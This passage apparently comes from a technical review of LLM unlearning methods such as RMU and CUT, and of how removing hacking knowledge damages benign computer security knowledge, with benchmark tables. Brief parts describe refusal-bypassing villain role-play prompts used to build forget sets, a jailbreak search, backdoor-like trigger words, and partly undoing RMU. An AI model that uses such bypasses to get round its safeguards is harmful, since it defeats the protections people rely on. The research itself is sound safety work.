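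A wide effect is also partly intended, because Li and colleagues hoped RMU would generalise to hacking questions that the forget set never mentions. The disruption becomes a problem when it extends to harmless knowledge, which the WMDP-Cyber score does not measure. Hu and colleagues also had a reason to favour their explanation, since SHRED did poorly on this test and they treat WMDP as outside SHRED's intended scope.

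### Replacing the forget set

A more direct way to study the influence of the text is to replace it and keep everything else the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, compared five cyber forget sets on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B:

- The original WMDP text from GitHub.
- CTFTime, a collection of write-ups in which contestants explain how they solved hacking puzzles.
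- Textbook, for which the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini wrote 4,000 chapters on cybersecurity for readers ranging from elementary school pupils to PhD students. Zhu and colleagues kept the 20,000 longest sentences.
- Keyword, a list of 20,000 short facts about cybersecurity by the same model.
- Filter, a set of research abstracts that the model had classified as "Computer Science".

The clearest comparison comes from Representation Rerouting, a method that, like RMU, changes internal activations. It brought WMDP-Cyber close to chance with every forget set, so the damage is easier to compare. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Cyber and on MMLU's computer security questions for the first four sets:

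| Forget set | Mistral, WMDP-Cyber | Mistral, computer security | Llama 3, WMDP-Cyber | Llama 3, computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.5% | 66.0% | 46.8% | 77.0% |
| Original WMDP text | 26.0% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 22.7% |
| CTFTime | 26.8% | 35.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| Textbook | 23.9% | 33.7% | 25.7% | 35.0% |
| Keyword | 24.9% | 51.7% | 29.6% | 30.0% |

The choice of text can greatly affect how much computer security knowledge a model keeps. On Mistral, unlearning with the original text reduced the computer security score to about chance, while the Keyword set removed just as much hacking knowledge and preserved nearly two thirds of the model's above-chance score. This advantage did not carry over to Llama 3, which scored 30.0% on computer security after unlearning with the Keyword set, so these results don't justify concluding that simple facts make a better forget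 set.

A forget set can also harm abilities that have no obvious connection with hacking. On Mistral, the original text lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic problems, from 50.2% to 3.7%, while the Textbook set lowered it only to 47.7%. On Llama 3, CTFTime lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 6.7%.

The Textbook results support Hu and colleagues' explanation without relying on their word matching. Zhu and colleagues print the openings of two passages from this set. One describes how a security team collects information after an incident, and the other recommends that organisations share what they know about threats. Both subjects are defensive, and the prompts asked for a textbook on cybersecurity in general, not on attacks. Training on this text still reduced the hacking score to about chance. The two passages may not be typical, but the result suggests the method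 suppressed cybersecurity as a broad subject rather than the particular facts in the text.

General text worked less well for biology, at least on Llama 3. With Representation Rerouting, the Keyword set removed about 79% of that model's above-chance score in cybersecurity but only 8% in biology. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where the set removed the whole above-chance score in cybersecurity and 71% in biology. This may be because many biology questions depend on specific facts that general statements about biosecurity do not cover.

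Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues simplified the Textbook set by leaving out the steps that made its chapters varied. They measured the results with a combined score that rises with forgetting and falls with damage to general abilities. The score stayed between 16.9 and 17.8 for all versions in cybersecurity, but in biology it fell from 17.8 with the full procedure to between 12.7 and 14.2 with the simpler ones.

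The Filter set's text covers the wrong subject, so using it with RMU on Llama 3 removed a great deal of legitimate knowledge and hardly any hacking knowledge. The hacking score was almost unchanged at 46.7%, but the computer security score fell to 26.3% and the MMLU average fell from 63.8% to 36.8%.

Some of these results need caution. Zhu and colleagues tried many settings and averaged the three that did best on a combined score, which included WMDP accuracy but not computer security. Their RMU results for Mistral are also hard to believe. Computer security accuracy stayed near 65% with all five forget sets, even CTFTime, which had reduced arithmetic accuracy to 4.5%. With the same model and method, the simplified Textbook sets lowered computer security accuracy to about 30%. The five scores near 65% may be a reporting error.

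### Forget sets written by the model itself

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, tried to match the forget set to a particular model's knowledge. Their procedure, BiForget, has the model write the text later used for unlearning. The model first lists topics in the subject, then answers questions about each one. Generation stops when new passages add little variety. The procedure then gives the model 1,000 prompts designed to get around its refusals, including an instruction to play a villain explaining a plan. Finally, the model writes questions and answers, and the procedure keeps those to which the model assigns a high probability, a sign that it may have memorised them.

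Xu and colleagues compared BiForget with the original WMDP text and with Zhu and colleagues' three generated sets on Llama 3 8B. They used RMU and two other methods, ELM and OBLIVIATE. The table gives the remaining accuracy, so lower scores mean more forgetting:

| Forget set | Cyber, RMU | Cyber, ELM | Cyber, OBLIVIATE | Biology, RMU | Biology, ELM | Biology, OBLIVIATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
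| Before unlearning | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Original WMDP text | 26.3% | 27.1% | 25.7% | 28.4% | 32.2% | 32.1% |
| BiForget | 28.6% | 33.9% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Textbook | 27.2% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 33.0% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Keyword | 38.2% | 46.3% | 30.6% | 70.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| Filter | 46.9% | 46.3% | 31.6% | 55.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% |

BiForget produced the most forgetting in biology with all three methods, but the original GitHub text produced the most in cybersecurity. Although the GitHub text is noisy, it is therefore hard to improve on for lowering the WMDP-Cyber score.

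The results with OBLIVIATE follow the pattern from Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Each of the three general sets removed at least 70% of the above-chance score in cybersecurity but no more than 26% in biology. With ELM, the same sets removed little in either field, and slightly less in cybersecurity than in biology. Whether general text is enough to suppress hacking knowledge therefore depends on the method.

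Xu and colleagues attribute BiForget's weaker cyber results to Llama 3's limited knowledge of the subject. A model that answers fewer than half of the questions correctly may generate vague or mistaken text on the topic. This explanation is incomplete, because BiForget only needs to capture the knowledge the model has, and a model with little knowledge has less to remove. Errors could still matter if they cause unlearning to target false statements instead of real knowledge.

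*Confess What You Know* (2026) shows how common such errors can be. It compared generated forget sets with 400 known question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Checking for made-up facts cut one generated set from 757 pairs to 300 and brought it closer to the known answers. The experiment did not involve cybersecurity, but it suggests caution in using unchecked text from a model with little knowledge of the subject.

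Relevance scores alone cannot show which forget set is best, partly because a guide to repairing a flaw can be just as relevant to cybersecurity as a guide to exploiting it. Xu and colleagues compared numerical representations of each set with the keyword for its field. The original cyber text was closest, at a distance of 9.0, followed by BiForget at 49.4 and Textbook at 63.4. These distances come from a two-dimensional map, which can distort gaps. On a direct similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the three sets scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 respectively. Zhu and colleagues asked two language models which of two passages was more relevant to cybersecurity. One model favored the original text over Textbook, and the other favored Textbook.

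The two comparisons also produced different results with the same model, method and text. With RMU and the Textbook set, Llama 3's biology score fell to 49.2% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments but to 33.0% in Xu and colleagues'. The second team's model also had a much lower MMLU average, 45.0% against 59.7%, so their settings may have favoured forgetting over preserving other knowledge. Small differences in scores between forget sets are therefore weak evidence that one text is better.

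Xu and colleagues report collateral damage to the MMLU average and arithmetic, but not to computer security. RMU preserved modestly more general knowledge with BiForget's text than with the original text, leaving the MMLU average at 62.7% rather than 59.1%.

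## How representation misdirection removes a subject

RMU trains a model to produce useless activations when it processes text like the forget set, while keeping its activations on the retain set unchanged. The damage to other subjects depends on which other texts the model processes much like the forget set.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Zephyr-7B). The vector passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it, and the model then converts the result into a score for every possible next token. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector there. The activation depends on the surrounding text as well as the token, so the word "shell" has a different activation in a hacking guide than in an article about snails.

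Every activation is a vector with a length and a direction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it adds to the vector. Li and colleagues trained only the MLPs because they believed MLPs hold the model's knowledge.

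### The two losses

RMU starts with two copies of the model and trains one while the other stays frozen for reference. The researcher picks a layer ℓ and draws a vector **u** by choosing each entry at random between 0 and 1 and rescaling the result to length 1. This vector then stays fixed for the whole run. The forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

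Here *x* is a passage from the forget set *D_f*, |*x*| is its number of tokens, and *t* is one of those tokens. The copy being trained has weights θ, and *h_θ*(*t*) is its activation for *t* at layer ℓ. The number *c* sets the length of the target, ‖·‖² is squared length, and 𝔼 is the average over passages. The loss is small when every token in a hacking passage has an activation close to *c***u**, whatever the passage is about.

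The retain loss compares the two copies on passages from the retain set *D_r*, with *h*₀(*t*) as the activation in the frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α sets the importance of retaining. For Zephyr-7B, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, used layer 7, *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200. These settings protect the retain set strongly. If a forget activation starts out very short, its loss is about 6.5², or 42. Moving a retain activation by a distance of only 0.19 costs the same amount.

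Li and colleagues calculate the loss at layer ℓ and update only that layer and the two before it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that training the earlier layers lets them influence the activation at ℓ while the target stays in one place. Updating so few layers also saves enough memory to make the method practical on a model as large as Yi-34B. The other 29 layers of Zephyr-7B keep their original weights and any hacking knowledge stored in them.

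Li and colleagues remove both subjects from the same model by alternating between updates on biology text and updates on cybersecurity text. Some of the finished model's damage in computer security could therefore come from the biology updates, and we can't tell from its scores how much each kind of update caused.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a 2024 training programme, mentions that the released Zephyr model has a separate random direction for each subject. The two directions are probably similar. Because every entry of **u** is positive, any two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

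### Why the output turns to gibberish

If training fully minimizes the forget loss, the later layers receive almost the same input for a question about firewalls as for one about memory errors. Dang and colleagues reasoned that this would make the model's next-token scores partly random and the model less confident. They gave Zephyr-7B the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, generated 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest score at every step. These scores were generally lower after RMU.

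The same reasoning helps explain why the jailbreak search on Yi-34B produced only gibberish. The search improves its string of nonsense by calculating how changing each token would affect the answer. When the activations stay near *c***u** whatever the prompt contains, this calculation gives almost no guidance. The search can therefore fail even if the knowledge is still in the model, so its failure is weaker evidence of removal than it first appears.

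The informal note supports this account by comparing the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version on a handful of hazardous prompts. Right after layer 7, the RMU model's activations diverged sharply from the original's and became unusually large in norm. Blocking the added direction made the model's sentences coherent again and restored part of its WMDP score. RMU therefore hides some knowledge behind noise, but part of its effect is harder to undo.

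The note suggests that RMU repurposes existing neurons. The training code changes only their output weights, so a neuron that used to fire on hacking text may still fire but now adds noise instead of its former output. Preliminary checks were inconclusive. If the idea is correct, a neuron that fires on both an exploit guide and a patching guide would add noise in both.

### From a novice direction to a random one

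CUT, the first version of the method, had a more specific goal, which was to give the model a beginner's grasp of hacking. Li and colleagues wrote six keywords for cybersecurity: exploit development, cybersecurity and hacking, malware analysis, reverse engineering, penetration testing, and vulnerability research. For each keyword *k*, they gave the frozen model one prompt calling it a novice at *k* and another calling it an expert. Subtracting the activations gave a "novice" direction:

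$$\mathbf{v}_k = h_0(\text{novice prompt}) - h_0(\text{expert prompt})$$

The forget loss then pushed activations that way, using a randomly chosen keyword for each batch:

$$L_{\text{forget}}^{\text{CUT}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - (h_0(x) + c\,\mathbf{v}_k) \rVert^2$$

The retain loss worked as it does in RMU. Li and colleagues set *c* to 50. They set α to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B but only 7 for Yi-34B, so the right balance varied widely between models.

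The keywords were meant to keep the removal precise, but they included malware analysis and penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), which are largely defensive work. CUT therefore steered the model towards being a novice in skills that Li and colleagues wanted to preserve.

Li and colleagues found that the novice directions were unnecessary. Their ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see whether it matters, showed that the unlearning came from the size of the activations, not their direction. They suggest that later layers have trouble processing activations that are too large. RMU therefore uses a random direction and no keywords.

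Dang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they raised *c*, accuracy on WMDP fell further, but so did the MMLU average. With *c* fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed at later ones, where the forget activations were already longer than 6.5. Reaching the target there would have required shrinking them, but their length hardly changed during training. The depth of the layer also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

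CUT added a vector to each passage's original activation, so passages on different topics still had different targets. RMU uses one target for every token, which erases those differences as well. That target is unrelated to hacking, so only the forget and retain sets determine which subject RMU removes. A malware analysis guide can still resemble the forget set, so dropping "malware analysis" from the keywords did nothing to protect that subject.

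### An invented example of spreading damage

Consider a single layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*. A training step on a hacking passage with input **a** changes the weights by −η**ga**ᵀ, where η is the step size and **g** (the gradient) shows how the loss responds to the layer's output. For another passage with input **b**, the output then moves by

$$-\eta\,\mathbf{g}\,(\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{b})$$

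If the two inputs have the same length, the second passage moves by the first passage's shift multiplied by their cosine similarity. Suppose the hacking passage moves by 10 units. The similarities below are made up:

| Passage | Similarity to the hacking passage | Shift | Squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking guide | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Guide to patching the same flaw | 0.9 | 9 | 81 |
| Encyclopedia article | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

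When Wikitext is the retain set, the retain loss includes the encyclopedia article's squared shift of 1 but not the patching guide's squared shift of 81.

Suppose the retain loss moves the encyclopedia article all the way back. If the article's similarity to the patching guide is also 0.1, this 1-unit correction moves the guide back by only 0.1 units. The guide is still 8.9 units from where it started, but raising α would not help because the retain loss is already zero.

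Putting the patching guide in the retain set would protect it, but moving it back by 9 units would also move the hacking guide back by 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 units, leaving a shift of only 1.9. Li and colleagues avoided this conflict by choosing Wikitext for the retain set. The two guides can still be separated in this example, because repeating both steps moves the hacking guide another 1.9 units each time and returns the patching guide to where it began. Moving the hacking guide 10 units would take a little over five rounds. At a similarity of 0.99 it would take about fifty, and at 1.0 it would be impossible.

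The example leaves out a great deal. RMU changes three layers with neurons that may fire on one passage but not on a similar one, so real shifts need not follow cosine similarity as closely as they do in the example. RMU also pulls activations towards a fixed point, and the pull weakens as they get closer. A passage has many tokens, each with its own activation. Even a large shift doesn't always change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

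The encyclopedia article's similarity may also be too low, because a model's internal representations of even unrelated texts can have a lot in common. The method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) removes these common components before calculating each weight update, because they contribute to unwanted disruption. If Wikipedia articles share more with security text than they do in the example, Wikitext gives more protection.

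Cybersecurity would fare worse than biology only if its attack and defence texts are closer together inside the model than the corresponding biology texts, or if the retain set covers them less well. The example doesn't show a difference between the two subjects, because a paper on enhancing viruses and a virology textbook could also have a similarity of 0.9.

### Retain text from the same field

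Dang and colleagues tried the alternative to Wikitext. They used Li and colleagues' unused biology and computing retain sets with Adaptive RMU, a variant that sets the target's length according to each passage's original activations. They tested the variant on Zephyr-7B at every layer from the third onwards, and four of the results show the range:

| Layer | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU average |
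|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 62.9% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 24.6% | 30.1% |
| 7 | 62.6% | 33.3% | 57.6% |
| 12 | 63.0% | 41.7% | 58.0% |

At most layers, the method removed almost nothing. At layer 6, it removed the hazardous knowledge along with most of the model's general knowledge. The most encouraging result for cybersecurity came at layer 7, where the model lost more than half of its above-chance score on that subject but only half a point on MMLU. Dang and colleagues kept the settings they had used with Wikitext, so better-tuned settings might do more. They also report no separate computer security score for these runs, though that is the score a closer retain set ought to protect.

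The researchers blame the poor results on overlap between the forget and retain texts, which they measured on 1,000 documents from each set. On average, 27.5% of the tokens in a computing retain document also appeared in a given cyber forget document, compared with 20.8% for biology. For pairs of neighbouring tokens, the figures were 12.3% for cyber and 5.5% for biology. This is some evidence that cybersecurity is harder to separate from related knowledge, but part of the overlap may come from the menus and buttons that GitHub pages share.

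### Single words can trigger the disruption

A model may also answer a harmless question wrongly because of one word in it. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced a wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget text. The correct answer was still there, and the inserted term was usually irrelevant to the question, but they report a 19% reduction in accuracy for the RMU model compared with the original.

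Their explanation is that RMU teaches the model to link words from the forget set with the random target. Such a word acts like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when a certain input appears. Larger values of *c* made the problem worse. The inserted term came from biology, so the size of the effect for hacking terms is unknown. It could matter a good deal, because it is hard to ask about defending a network without words such as "exploit" and "payload".

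### LLMU, SCRUB and SSD

Li and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones, each of which they had to adapt.

LLMU trains a model to do badly at predicting the text it is meant to forget, to give unrelated responses to that text, and to behave as before on ordinary text. Li and colleagues cut each training sample to 200 characters, so many GitHub documents may have contributed little more than menu text.

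SCRUB (Scalable Remembering and Unlearning Unbound) uses the frozen original model as a teacher and trains a copy of it as the student. Training alternates between making the student's predictions differ from the teacher's on the forget set and making them match on the retain set, here Wikitext. Li and colleagues usually trained for 600 steps and stopped the forget-set updates after 300.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. A weight that matters for both should stay largely intact, even if the model's hacking ability depends on it.

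LLMU and SCRUB work on a model's predictions, whereas RMU works on its activations. In their 2025 paper, Dang and colleagues argue that the two approaches have much the same effect, because random noise in the activations also makes the model predict the forget text worse. If the noise averages zero and has variance μ in every direction, the expected loss rises by roughly

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\operatorname{Tr}(H)$$

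where Tr(*H*) is the total curvature of the loss around the original activation. The derivation assumes that the noise is small. RMU's push is large and always goes the same way, so the result explains RMU only loosely.

The comparison with these baselines also somewhat favored RMU. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues note that SCRUB does poorly when most of the relevant training data is unavailable, as it is here. Outperforming them is therefore an easy test for RMU, and gives little indication of how much defensive knowledge a better method could save.

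## How far computer security and computer science scores fell in the original experiments

RMU lowered accuracy in computer security by at least 20 percentage points on every model that Li and colleagues tested, while college computer science changed little. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, with the WMDP scores taken on the revised questions:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
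|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| Computer security | 65% → 45% | 84% → 46% | 80% → 58% |
| College computer science | 50% → 49% | 63% → 57% | 64% → 67% |
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The hacking score ended within six points of chance on all three models, so by this measure the removal mostly worked. It did the most collateral damage to Yi-34B, whose computer security score fell from 84%, about level with GPT-4, to 46%, far below the much smaller Zephyr-7B's score before unlearning.

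Biology shows a similar contrast between subjects close to the removed knowledge and those further from it. Virology accuracy fell to about chance on Zephyr-7B and below chance on Yi-34B, while Mixtral lost 63% of its above-chance accuracy in the subject. College biology held up much better. Li and colleagues write that RMU maintains general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science, which is a fair description of the college-level results but not of those for virology or computer security.

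The college computer science questions have little to do with hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues print an example in which several processors share one connection to memory, and the task is to work out what fraction of the connection's capacity a single processor uses. Each instruction takes 500 nanoseconds and makes two memory requests, and 1% of requests miss the processor's own fast memory. A miss adds 2,000 nanoseconds and occupies the shared connection for half of that time. On average, misses therefore add 40 nanoseconds to each instruction and occupy the connection for 20 of them, so one processor uses 20/540, or 1/27, of the capacity. A model can solve this without knowing anything about attacks, and the question bears little resemblance to the text in the forget set.

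A stable score on MMLU's college computer science questions is weak evidence that a model kept the computing knowledge closer to security, such as how a network protocol works or how a program manages memory. MMLU also has a high school computer science subject, covering topics such as arrays and iteration, but Li and colleagues single out only the college subject, so their evidence that general computing knowledge survives comes from one short exam.

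### What the MMLU average hides

The MMLU average fell by only 1.0 point on Zephyr-7B, 2.0 on Yi-34B and 1.1 on Mixtral. This average barely reflects losses in computer security because so few of its questions cover the subject. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a model-testing toolkit, lists 14,042 test questions, of which 100 are on computer security. Yi-34B's 38 additional wrong answers in that subject lower its average by only 0.27 points, and a drop to chance would have lowered Zephyr-7B's average by 0.28 points. If each of the 57 subjects had equal weight, Yi-34B's loss in computer security would still lower its average by only 0.67 points.

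The damage to Zephyr-7B was also concentrated in computer security and virology. These subjects make up less than 2% of the test but account for about 64 additional wrong answers, nearly half of the one-point fall in the average score. The other 55 subjects account for the rest.

Li and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies over several turns of conversation. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's grade only from 7.33 to 7.20. A model can therefore lose much of its security knowledge and still chat fluently about most things, so a conversation test is no better at revealing the loss.

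Later papers often report only the average MMLU score. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses MMLU accuracy as a "sanity check for utility retention", and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) also uses it to measure retained knowledge when removing hazardous biology and hacking knowledge. The average can reveal general damage to a model, but not the loss of defensive security knowledge alone.

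### Two comparisons with opposite results

One way to compare the two fields is to divide the points lost in the most closely related school subject by the points lost on the hazardous-knowledge test. Zephyr-7B lost 20 points in computer security and 15.8 on WMDP-Cyber, a ratio of about 1.3.

Another measure is the share lost, meaning the part of a subject's above-chance accuracy that disappears. Zephyr-7B began 40 points above chance in computer security and lost 20 of them, which is 50%. The results for all three models are:

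| Measure | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per point, computer security | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Cost per point, virology | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share lost, computer security | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| Share lost, virology | 97% | over 100% | 63% |

On every model, cybersecurity looks worse than biology when measured by damage per point, but better when measured by share lost. A share above 100% means the score ended below chance.

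The disagreement comes mostly from the starting scores. Let *H* be a test's headroom, its distance above chance before unlearning, and let *s* be the share of that headroom that unlearning removes. Then

$$\text{cost per point} = \frac{s_{\text{near}}\,H_{\text{near}}}{s_{\text{target}}\,H_{\text{target}}}$$

where "near" is the school subject and "target" is the hazardous test. For Zephyr-7B, the headroom was 40 points in computer security but only 19 on WMDP-Cyber. In biology the order was reversed, with about 27 points in virology and 38.7 on WMDP-Bio.

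Suppose a very crude method reduced all four scores to chance. It would not have separated hazardous from benign knowledge in either field, yet the computer security score would fall by 40/19, or 2.1, points for each point removed from WMDP-Cyber, while the equivalent ratio in biology would be about 0.7. Cybersecurity would look three times as bad purely because Zephyr-7B started much further above chance on introductory security than on the hacking questions. The other two models also started at least twice as far above chance in computer security as on WMDP-Cyber.

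Comparing the share lost avoids this problem if unlearning removed a similar share of the hazardous score in both fields. The shares were roughly matched, with RMU removing 79% to 84% of the above-chance score on WMDP-Cyber and 82% to 89% on WMDP-Bio. Accuracy fell by a smaller share in computer security than in virology. This suggests that RMU separated hacking from introductory security somewhat better than it separated hazardous biology from introductory virology.

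The number of computer security points lost per point of reduction in the hacking score is still useful to a developer deciding whether to apply unlearning to a particular model. Whatever the reason for that ratio, the developer cares how much ordinary security knowledge users will lose and how much hazardous knowledge will be removed. On Yi-34B, users would lose 38 points in computer security for a 20.7-point reduction in the hacking score, which is a poor trade even if virology lost a larger share.

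Zephyr-7B may have lost more than 1.3 points in computer security for each point of hazardous knowledge removed, because Easley and Farquhar's sample suggests that only 7 to 16 of the points it scored above chance reflected hazardous knowledge. If RMU removed all of them, the model lost between 1.3 and 2.9 points in computer security for each one.

### Virology and computer security are not equally close to their targets

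Both comparisons assume that virology is about as close to hazardous biology as computer security is to hacking, but it may well be closer. In the first release of WMDP-Bio, 866 of the 1,520 questions came from three categories largely about viruses (dual-use virology, enhanced pandemic pathogens and viral vectors), so introductory virology covers the same organisms as much of the target. MMLU's computer security questions include cryptography, a topic absent from the search phrases for the cyber forget set. If RMU didn't affect performance on the cryptography questions, the share lost in computer security would be smaller, even if RMU had removed all the knowledge of malware and software flaws that the subject tests. Li and colleagues give one score for the whole subject, so nobody can check this from their results.

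Whether CUT damaged related knowledge more in cybersecurity or in biology depends on which MMLU biology subject is used for comparison. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to Yi-34B, the model lost 64% of its above-chance accuracy in computer security, compared with 92% in virology and 10% in college biology. Dang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, name computer security and college biology as the MMLU subjects closely related to the two forget sets, and leave out virology. I know of no neutral way to choose between the two biology subjects, and a fair comparison would need exams that experts had matched for closeness to the hazardous material.

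The virology exam is also badly flawed. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from every MMLU subject. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. For one question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. The paper does not list computer security among the subjects with errors in more than a tenth of questions.

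These errors help explain why virology scores start so low. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 58.2% in virology and 93.9% in college biology. In Gema and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 60% on the full virology sample and 86% on the questions without errors. The other leading models scored 55% to 60% on the full sample and 88% to 93% on the questions without errors.

A faulty exam compresses the range of scores, so it also understates how many points a model loses. On the sound questions, GPT-4's lead over chance was 61 points instead of 35, about 1.7 times as large. If the unlearned models' losses grew by the same factor on a clean exam, the loss per point in biology would rise to about 1.4 on Zephyr-7B, 1.4 on Yi-34B and 0.7 on Mixtral, compared with 1.3, 1.8 and 1.0 in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity's disadvantage would vanish on Zephyr-7B and shrink on the other two. The factor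 comes from a much stronger model and may not carry over, but it is large enough to make the original gap between the two fields doubtful. The share lost should be less distorted, because the errors compress both the loss and the starting lead over chance.

### How much of this could be chance

EvalScope lists 100 questions each for computer security and college computer science, 144 for college biology and 166 for virology. With 100 questions, the standard error is five points for a single score and about seven points for the difference between two scores, if the scores are independent.

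The scores before and after unlearning are not quite independent, because the model answers the same questions both times. If Yi-34B's six-point fall in college computer science came from six answers changing, all from right to wrong, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. If 20 answers got worse and 14 got better, luck could easily explain the same fall. Li and colleagues do not report which answers changed, so either is possible.

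The losses in computer security are too large to attribute to sampling error. Even with the larger standard error, which treats the scores as independent, they are about three standard errors on Zephyr-7B, three and a half on Mixtral and six on Yi-34B. The changes in college computer science, of −1, −6 and +3 points, are all smaller than one such error. They are compatible with no damage, but also with a loss of several points that the exam is too short to detect.

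Scores on these small exams are unsteady. Before any unlearning, Yi-34B scored 67% in college computer science in Li and colleagues' first set of results and 63% in the revised set, although the MMLU questions were the same. A change in the testing setup, or something equally minor, moved the score by four points, which is most of the six-point drop attributed to RMU in the same model.

Noise also weakens the comparison between fields. Treating the before and after scores as independent, I estimate that the gap in loss per point is about one standard error on Zephyr-7B, two on Mixtral and three on Yi-34B. The gap in share lost runs in the other direction and is about two and a half standard errors on Zephyr-7B, a little over one on Mixtral and roughly three on Yi-34B. The agreement among the three models is less reassuring than it looks because they all took the same exams, so an oddity in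 the hundred computer security questions would affect all three results.

### CUT and the older methods

Li and colleagues' first set of results, on the earlier WMDP questions, covers CUT on two models and LLMU, SCRUB and SSD on Zephyr-7B:

| Model and method | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | College computer science | WMDP-Bio | Virology | College biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
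| Zephyr-7B, before | 42.9% | 63.0% | 50.0% | 65.5% | 52.4% | 65.3% | 58.5% |
| LLMU | 38.2% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 59.5% | 40.3% | 54.2% | 45.2% |
| SCRUB | 37.3% | 62.0% | 49.0% | 43.4% | 41.0% | 53.5% | 51.9% |
| SSD | 34.0% | 55.0% | 38.0% | 55.2% | 40.4% | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| CUT | 24.9% | 50.0% | 47.0% | 29.3% | 22.9% | 64.6% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 45.8% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 76.3% | 56.6% | 88.2% | 72.9% |
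| CUT | 29.2% | 46.0% | 52.0% | 30.9% | 27.7% | 81.9% | 69.0% |

LLMU and CUT both lowered Zephyr-7B's computer security score by 13 points, to 50%. LLMU lowered the MMLU average by about as much, 13.3 points, so it had made the model worse in general while removing little hacking knowledge. CUT lowered the average by only 1.5 points, so its damage fell mainly on subjects close to the targets. Only CUT's results suggest that the method has trouble separating hacking from the rest of computer security.

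SSD lowered the college computer science score by 12 points and the computer security score by 8. The average across all subjects fell by 17 points, so this too looks like general harm.

SCRUB lowered the scores in computer security and college computer science by only one point each, but it also removed less than a third of the above-chance score on WMDP-Cyber. A method that leaves most of the hacking knowledge in place can easily preserve related knowledge. SCRUB also lowered the scores in virology and college biology by more than 11 points each. Li and colleagues report different SCRUB scores in their summary of the main results, with 38.4% on WMDP-Cyber and an MMLU average of 53.7%, but those scores also show that SCRUB removed little of the hacking knowledge.

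RMU's loss per point was higher in cybersecurity than in biology, but CUT's results differed between models. On Zephyr-7B, CUT's loss per point was slightly higher in biology, at 0.8 compared with 0.7 in cybersecurity. On Yi-34B, it was 2.3 in cybersecurity and 0.6 in biology. SCRUB and SSD also had a higher loss per point in biology, while LLMU had a higher one in cybersecurity. The share lost was more consistent, with virology losing a larger share than computer security under every method and on both models.

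CUT probably harmed Yi-34B's general computing knowledge, but it is uncertain whether RMU harmed it less. The model's college computer science score fell 15 points with CUT, from 67% to 52%, and 6 points with RMU, from 63% to 57%. The 15-point fall is a little over two standard errors. Four of the nine points separating the two falls come from the lower starting score in the revised results. The other five are the difference between the final scores, which is within the range of chance.

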